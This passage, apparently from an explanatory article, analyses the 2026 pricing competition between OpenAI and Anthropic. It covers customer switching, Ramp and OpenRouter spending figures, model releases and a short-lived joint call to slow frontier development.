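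OpenAI cut its prices in July and August, while Anthropic was still trying to charge some customers more. Parekh cites managers at three software companies who said that Anthropic ended their discounts once they reached the usage limits in their contracts. The companies then had to negotiate a new contract or pay higher prices.

Many customers moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. 凤凰网, summarising another Wall Street Journal report, cites OpenRouter's data on about 120,000 companies that used either developer's models. Anthropic's share of their combined spending on the two fell from three quarters at the start of the year to about half in September. David Hsu, chief executive of the software company Retool, said the company now mainly used OpenAI's models and paid about 20 per cent less than it would with Anthropic's. He also objected to Anthropic's policy of keeping Fable customers' data for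 30 days, so price wasn't his only reason for switching.

In mid-September, Ramp's customers spent more on OpenAI than on Anthropic for the first time since December 2025. Anthropic regained a narrow lead within days, and Kharazian's later figures show that the lead then widened.

| Among Ramp's customers | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses paying the developer, April | 32.3% | 34.4% |
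| Businesses paying the developer, October | 40.6% | 44.8% |
| Change in spending, October | +2.1% | +0.5% |
| Change in spending, November | −6.2% | +5.5% |

Both developers gained customers during the price war, and Anthropic gained slightly more. If the two had received equal amounts in September, Anthropic would have been about 11 per cent ahead by November. Ramp's customers are mostly fast-growing companies that use a lot of technology, so the whole market may have moved differently.

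Anthropic didn't visibly slow its research while it was losing ground. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company bought $5 billion of short-term computing capacity in the third quarter. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, both better and cheaper than the models they replaced. Customers' spending on its models recovered after it had both cut prices and improved the models, so the figures can't show which mattered more.

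The two companies kept competing even though both had called for a slowdown. Amodei published a proposal to "pace the frontier" in mid-September, and Altman supported it. The companies put out rival releases about a week later, on 22 September, though Nolan points out that neither was a major step up in capability. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 had gone through its most rigorous alignment testing so far, so there is no sign that the price war made it cut testing short.

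OpenAI was trying to win customers, not to slow Anthropic's research, but the effect on Anthropic's revenue would have been the same. The result might have been different for a rival without Anthropic's access to money, but OpenAI would still have had other competitors to slow. The share of Ramp's businesses that paid SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rose by 2.2 percentage points in October to 6.3 per cent. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, expects SpaceXAI to put more pressure on both leaders' prices.
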